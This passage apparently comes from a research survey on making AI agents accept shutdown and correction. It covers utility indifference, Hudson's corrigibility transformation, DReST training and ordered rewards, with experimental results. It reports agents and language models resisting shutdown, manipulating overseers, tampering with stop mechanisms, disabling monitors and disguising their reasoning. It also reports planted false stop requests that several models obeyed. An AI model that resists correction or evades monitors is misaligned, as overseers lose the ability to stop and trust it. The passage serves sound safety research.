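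Armstrong and O'Rourke fix the time of the change in advance. If the agent can influence the time, the extra term also gives it a motive to do so. With ε = 0.1 in the endless factory, the change is worth 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 210, so the agent gains 10 and will try to hasten the change. Holtman simulated a variant that multiplies the whole correction by 0.9. By the same arithmetic, the change is then worth 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190, a loss of 10. The simulated agent made the desired choice, the second assembly line with a stop function, but also lobbied to delay the press.

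Holtman's own answer is to make the reward function part of the world, where the agent can protect or change it, and to have the agent judge any later version of itself by its current function. An agent without the correction would waste cars on lobbying, so the agent now has a reason to keep the correction, though a weak one. It refused four free petrol cars in exchange for deleting the correction but accepted six. With an added penalty of 10,000 for any change to the function, it took just over 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. Holtman warns that a very large penalty would make the agent devote many resources to guarding against remote dangers such as meteorites, and would let anyone extort cars from it by threatening to tamper with the reward function.

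### Which guarantees of human control remain

Carey and Everitt ask what people need from a shutdown system and then check whether indifference provides it. In their model, an agent acts, a person may request shutdown, and the agent acts again. Their algorithm for utility indifference finds the agent's best second action for each possible first action and uses these to compute the correction of Soares and colleagues. It then picks the policy with the highest total utility when that correction is added after every shutdown request.

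An agent is called *shutdown instructable* if it has three properties. Such an agent has been proven to benefit the person on average, or at least do no harm.

| Property | Meaning | Under utility indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The agent and everything it has built shut down whenever the person asks | Only for requests that actually occur, and only if the agent's first action left shutdown possible |
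| Vigilance | The person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, it is better than continuing | Assumed |
| Caution | Shutting the agent down would do no harm on average | Assumed |

Caution is meant to stop an agent from making itself indispensable, since a vigilant person would then never ask it to stop. The theorem for utility indifference also assumes that each instruction has some chance of occurring whatever the agent does. Causal indifference still assumes vigilance and caution, but beyond these it requires only that some policy is obedient. It then secures full obedience, which is why the agent avoids building unstoppable successors.

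The assumption of vigilance can fail for both methods. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person wants shutdown half the time and asks for it exactly then, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may not ask. Indifference removes the agent's motive to change the request, but its reward function favours manipulation for another reason, if only slightly. Both kinds of indifferent agent therefore manipulate the person and then obey whatever request comes. The person's expected utility is −0.25, compared with 0 for an agent that shuts down.

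Carey and Everitt call an agent *non-obstructive* if running it would remain at least as good for people as shutting it down, even if their preferences and requests changed. They prove that an agent has this property, for all changes that leave people vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An agent that merely guesses correctly when people want it off can lack this property, because it may ignore their requests once they simply want to be obeyed.

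Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It satisfies all three constraints whenever some policy can, but checking vigilance and caution requires the person's true utility function. They point out that a designer who had that function could have the agent maximise it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

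## Reward transformations that favour accepting shutdown

An exactly compensated agent neither gains nor loses by being shut down, so any small side benefit can determine whether it interferes with the shutdown button. A designer who wants the agent to prefer accepting shutdown must deliberately give up policy invariance, because the reward has to change which policies are optimal. However, a fixed bonus for being shut down would give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Hudson avoids this by rewarding the agent for being willing to accept a shutdown request, whether or not one arrives.

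### Four changes to the reward

In Hudson's model, people can change the agent's goal (its reward function and discount factor) through designated channels. Hudson calls such a change an update and treats shutdown as one kind.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 by taking a direct route. It has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request on the way, and earns nothing if it obeys. If it instead takes a detour past a button that blocks these requests, it earns 9. Hudson's corrigibility transformation makes four changes.

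1. Each action now includes a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives during it. Refusing costs nothing and always works, so the robot no longer needs the detour. It can earn 10 by going directly and refusing.
2. The discount factor becomes zero. The agent then considers only its next reward and has no reason to protect its goal for later.
3. That next reward is the value of the chosen action under the original goal, calculated as if the agent refused any update. Going directly now gives 10 whether the robot accepts or refuses.
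4. The agent gets a bonus δ for accepting.

The new reward is

R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + (δ if the agent accepts).

The table uses δ = 2.

| Choice | Original value | Value as if refused | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9 | 11 |

The robot takes the direct route and accepts any request, as the designer wants. Any positive bonus δ has this effect, because accepting never changes the first term. A bonus for the shutdown itself would have to match the value the robot loses by shutting down. The robot also has no reason to provoke requests, because it gets δ even when none arrives.

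### The same reward in terms of shaping

When Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward of an action is its advantage, Q* − V*, so a learner with no foresight can choose correctly from the next reward alone. Hudson's second and third changes use the same fact, although the paper does not mention shaping. If the agent refuses every update, it faces the uninterrupted task, so the new reward is

R_C(s, a) = A*(s, a) + V*(s) + (δ if the agent accepts),

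where A* and V* belong to that task. V*(s) is the same for every action in a state and doesn't affect the choice. Subtracting V* = 10 from the last column of the table leaves 0, 2, −1 and 1, which are the advantages of the two routes with and without the bonus. With δ = 0, the agent would rank the routes as a compensated agent does and be just as indifferent to shutdown.

Setting the discount factor to zero makes accurate value estimates more important. Under ordinary shaping, a poor potential still leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the agent also counts later rewards. Hudson's agent counts only the next reward, so it will take the detour if it overestimates the detour's value by more than 1.

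Hudson proposes learning the values with a critic. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing have the same outcome, so either choice provides data for both. When a request does arrive, only a refusal shows what continuing would have been worth. Hudson therefore suggests making some attempts to accept fail during training, which serves the same purpose as Orseau and Armstrong's unreliable button. A critic that can influence the choice of action may also favour actions whose results are easy to predict. To prevent this, Hudson proposes making two critics compete, so that neither gains from which action is chosen.

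### What the main theorem assumes

Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if the agent's optimal actions would stay the same in a world where designated updates arrived but left its goal unchanged. The main theorem is that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. The new goal also has an optimal policy that matches the original policy except that it accepts updates, so both policies earn the same expected reward under the original goal until the first update request arrives.

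The second part requires that the environment respond to the agent's actions and not to its goal. People may treat agents with different goals differently, but Hudson expects this to favour corrigible agents, because people will cooperate with them more readily. The theorem extends to tasks with hidden states, as long as the agent can observe its own goal. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal would earn more of the original reward if goals survived every update.

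The agent receives the bonus for deciding to accept, whether or not the channel works. A robot that strips its stop button for parts and then "accepts" every update still receives the bonus. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation gives the agent no strict incentive to avoid blocking updates when blocking them doesn't reduce its reward, and recommends building the channels so that disrupting them always does. If disrupting them brings even a small gain, the transformed agent has an incentive to do so, as a compensated agent would.

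For agents that build other agents, Hudson adds a penalty larger than the range of Q for any action that creates an incorrigible agent. The agent can also refuse updates to its successors without penalty, so it has no reason to prefer successors that people cannot correct. The proof assumes a known list of forbidden actions. Hudson suggests that in the near term the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

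### Interruptible goals and compensation

Stopping an agent partway through an action can leave the world in a different state. Hudson calls a corrigible goal *interruptible* if its optimal actions also stay the same whatever state an interruption leaves behind. The transformed goal is interruptible because its reward depends on a value calculated as if no interruption occurred.

Hudson then argues that, when the set of actions is rich enough, every interruptible goal must have a discount factor of zero and a reward that depends only on the state and the chosen action. The set is rich enough if every action has an alternative whose probability of leading to an update exceeds the total difference between the two actions' uninterrupted outcomes. Hudson calls such goals non-consequentialist. The transformed goal still depends on predicted consequences through Q, but what actually happens afterwards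 can't change the reward.

This result seems to conflict with the compensation theorem, because a compensated agent has a positive discount factor and earns reward for real outcomes. An example shows how far the two results agree. Suppose a robot can take a fast route to a state worth 10 or a slow route to a state worth 9, and people stop it on arrival in 80% of cases on either route. The uninterrupted outcomes differ by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 in probability, which is less than 0.8, so the example meets Hudson's condition. If people stopped the robot midway instead, the fast route would leave it with a spilled load in a state worth 4, while the slow route would still leave it in a state worth 9.

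| Payment for a stop | Fast and slow, stopped on arrival | Fast and slow, stopped midway |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the state where the robot stops | 10 and 9 | 5.2 and 9 |
| Value the chosen route would have had without a stop | 10 and 9 | 10 and 9 |

The compensation in the first row, derived earlier, makes the robot indifferent to being shut down in a given state but not to being moved into a worse state. The robot therefore switches to the slow route when people stop it midway. Its goal is corrigible but not interruptible, as Hudson's result predicts.

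The second row is interruptible, even though the robot still earns reward for where it arrives whenever nobody stops it. Hudson's proof doesn't account for this kind of compensation, because Hudson infers from corrigibility that the reward cannot depend on whether an update occurred. Compensation that exactly replaces the reward lost to an update does depend on whether the update occurred, yet it leaves the optimal actions unchanged. So although Hudson states the result for every goal, it holds only for rewards that don't depend on whether an update occurred.

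Interruptibility in this sense can also be undesirable. A robot with the second payment takes the fast route even if four out of five trips end with a spilled load, and Hudson's agent would do the same.

### The gridworld experiments

Hudson's first experiment extends the off-switch gridworld. The agent must cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32, and each tile has a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown attempt. Only one tile is a designated shutdown channel, but each has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the undesignated tile, leave the designated one enabled and accept its shutdown request.

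Hudson trained five versions of an actor-critic network, with 64 runs of each. The table shows the results when the undesignated tile was already off.

| Training | Disabled the designated tile | Refused a request | Accepted a request | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 85.9% | 7.8% | 89.1% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 0% | 84.4% | 7.8% | 87.5% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 0% | 82.8% | 9.4% | 89.1% |
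| Unable to refuse | 79.7% | 0% | 1.6% | 70.3% |
| Transformation, δ = 8 | 0% | 0% | 92.2% | 7.8% |

Since requests arrive only 90% of the time, an acceptance rate of 92.2% is about the highest possible. When both tiles were active, the transformed agents accepted a shutdown in 89.1% of runs and reached the goal in the rest, so the undesignated tile stopped none of them. The agents that couldn't refuse usually disabled the designated tile, as the theory predicts.

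The agents with a reward of 128 for shutting down should have accepted shutdown too, because the goal earned them only a quarter as much. They had evidently not found their best policy. Every version trained on 512 episodes that demonstrated refusal, then on only 1,024 of its own. The untransformed agents learned much more slowly, probably because they were rewarded for shutting down only when a request arrived, while the transformed agents got their bonus at every step. The comparison shows that the transformation is easy to learn from this starting point, but not how agents with the large reward would behave after more training.

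In the second experiment, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update 90% of the time, and the updated agent avoids unripe fruit. Hudson trained 32 agents of each kind and tested each in 1,024 random gridworlds. The table shows how often an agent accepted an update within 32 steps.

| Training | Fruit on 60% of tiles | Fruit on 40% | Fruit on 20% |
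|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Unable to refuse | 30.0% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Reward of 64 for updating | 96.4% | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| Transformation, δ = 2 | 97.7% | 98.2% | 95.0% |

Where fruit was plentiful, agents that couldn't refuse picked 0.33 supervised fruit on average, compared with 7.82 for the standard agents. They also picked a third fewer ripe fruit, so avoiding supervision reduced their useful work. The large reward did nearly as well as the transformation there, but agents trained with it often passed a ripe fruit to look for a supervised one.

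Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Stating their goal in transformed form reduced the share of runs in which they disabled a monitor from 73.4% to 1.0%, and the share in which they tried to disguise their reasoning from 17.3% to 0.1%. However, the new prompt explicitly told the models not to disable the monitor, so the test shows that they followed an instruction. It doesn't show what training on the transformed reward would do.

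### Indifference to how long a run lasts

The theorems that predict resistance to shutdown assume that an agent can rank any two outcomes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST). Such an agent prefers a good short trajectory to a bad short one, but has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one. In practice, an agent that lacks a preference chooses at random. Thornley proves that POST, with some other conditions, implies *neutrality*, meaning that the agent never accepts a worse result at every length to make some lengths more likely.

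The training method is the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small task many times in a row. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same run length, and k is the number of lengths available. The last quantity, m, is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length.

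Suppose the best short run collects 2 and the best long run collects 4. Dividing by m makes both worth 1, much as compensation makes shutdown and continuing equally valuable. A learner might still settle on one length, so the factor with λ reduces the reward for repeating a length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times gets a factor of 0.81 for choosing it again and 1.23 for switching. Over 32 rounds, the factor averages about 0.50 for an agent that always chooses the same length and about 1.02 for one that chooses by coin toss.

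Like compensation, DReST requires an optimal value, m, but *Towards Shutdownable Agents* notes that a rough approximation of m is enough to make the agent's choice substantially random.

Thornley and colleagues tried DReST on simple gridworld agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) later tested it on neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Each gridworld had a button that lengthened the run. They trained the networks with PPO or A2C for 100 million steps, then tested them in gridworlds the networks had not seen. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the run length it chose. *Neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of length, with a maximum of 1 bit when it chooses between two lengths equally often.

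| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

These agents still leaned towards one length, since a neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing it about 79% of the time. Agents with the ordinary reward did better than DReST agents on the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

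A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts about run length. It then tested whether they would give something up to influence a shutdown, which the training prompts had not covered. In one example, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend effort to change the chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers both scores by 1. The average score rises from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximises its expected score should spend the effort. A neutral model should decline, because its score would be lower at each run length.

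| Model | Average probability of paying | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

DReST roughly halved the average probability of influencing the shutdown but didn't bring it close to zero. In control prompts where influencing the shutdown improved the score at every trajectory length, the trained Qwen model favoured doing so, as the theory predicts. The trained Llama model still tended not to, so it had partly learned to avoid influencing the shutdown itself.

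Thorstad objects that DReST reduces performance and that the usefulness score does not reflect the loss. If the best short run yields 2 coins and the best long run yields 4, an ordinary agent collects 4 and a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the long run yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 51, yet both agents would still have a usefulness of 1. Thornley replies that when shutdown times are uncertain, a neutral agent behaves like one that is certain it cannot change the odds of shutdown, so it can still work towards long-term results. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves testing this to future work.

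Hudson accepts the point about performance and adds that this kind of agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose a shutdown mechanism works 999 times in 1,000, and the agent can tamper with it to raise the chance of failure to 90%. Tampering doesn't change the agent's results if the shutdown still works, and improves them by 0.1 if it fails. Under neutrality, the agent compares its options separately for each run length, so it must tamper, because tampering does no worse if the run is short and slightly better if it is long. Neutrality stops the agent from accepting worse results to avoid shutdown, but neither neutrality nor compensation stops it from avoiding shutdown when that improves its results.

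POST doesn't settle what happens with successors either. In the discussion under the online version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, an author concedes that such an agent would create other agents if this looked worthwhile at every run length. The author expects copies to inherit its neutrality and expects people to notice the attempt, since the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide it.

### Several rewards in strict order

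Hudson and Thornley both train the agent on a single reward. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward stream can meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues in every task of a certain kind. These tasks have three features:

- an "off" action that leads to a state with zero reward forever
- a tampering action that replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward
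- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that give the agent positive reward.

The tampering action shows why the result is plausible. If the highest normal reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that doesn't tamper can get a discounted return of at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while one that tampers immediately gets more than 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18. Compensating the agent for shutdown doesn't help, because it would tamper even if nobody could interrupt it.

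The result assumes a discount factor above zero, so it doesn't cover Hudson's transformation. Hudson's agent also receives its reward before it carries out the action, so tampering comes too late to raise that reward. This protection depends on how the critic learns, because a critic trained on the inflated rewards that followed earlier tampering would give the tampering action a very high value.

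Nayebi's alternative uses five rewards with strictly decreasing weights α₁ to α₅. In order of priority, they reward the agent for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. In a version of Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, the first gives +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off. If the task reward lies between −B and B, the weights must satisfy

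2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅.

The left side is how much of the first reward the agent loses by acting without waiting. The right side is the most it could gain by doing so from the rewards for truthfulness, avoiding side effects and doing the task combined. Two similar conditions protect truthfulness and caution. Nayebi proves that, under these conditions, the agent always waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth, and pursues its task only within those limits. Like Hudson's δ, the first reward is for a choice the agent makes before the human decides, so the agent has no reason to make the human choose shutdown.

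The designer needs to know only how large the task reward can be, which is far less information than compensation requires. But an agent that always waits does so even when it knows better than the human, which makes the average result worse in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example.

The weighted sum is still a single number. The one-round game contains no tampering action, so this theorem doesn't show how the ordering would handle one. Nayebi also proves a version for longer tasks and agents that create successors. This version bounds the probability of a safety failure if the agent has learned each reward accurately and plans almost optimally.

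### Measurements on language models

Most tests of shutdown behaviour in language models check whether a model stops when told to. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests on seven models and found average non-compliance rates of 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

In these tests, a model could check whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without signatures and planted false stop requests in files the models read while working. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

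| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signatures | Ignored a genuine request, without signatures | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

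Without signatures, the models that stopped most reliably for genuine requests also tended to be the easiest to stop with false ones. Hudson's transformation applies only to updates through designated channels, so an agent trained this way would also need a way to recognise those channels. Recognition alone doesn't ensure compliance, since about 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid.

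Thorstad reviews another experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which thirteen models worked through mathematics problems until they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction that put shutdown above everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a separate study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour.

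Neither Biyani and colleagues nor Schlatter and colleagues tested a model trained with Hudson's, Thornley's or Nayebi's rewards. The language-model evidence for these methods comes from Hudson's prompts, which involved no training, and from the DReST experiments, in which models chose between written options. In an earlier DReST test by Cullen and colleagues, a smaller model could extend its run by influencing a human overseer. It did so on 47% of prompts, compared with 91% for a model trained on an ordinary reward. The tests by Biyani and colleagues cannot detect such influence because they begin when the shutdown request arrives. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.
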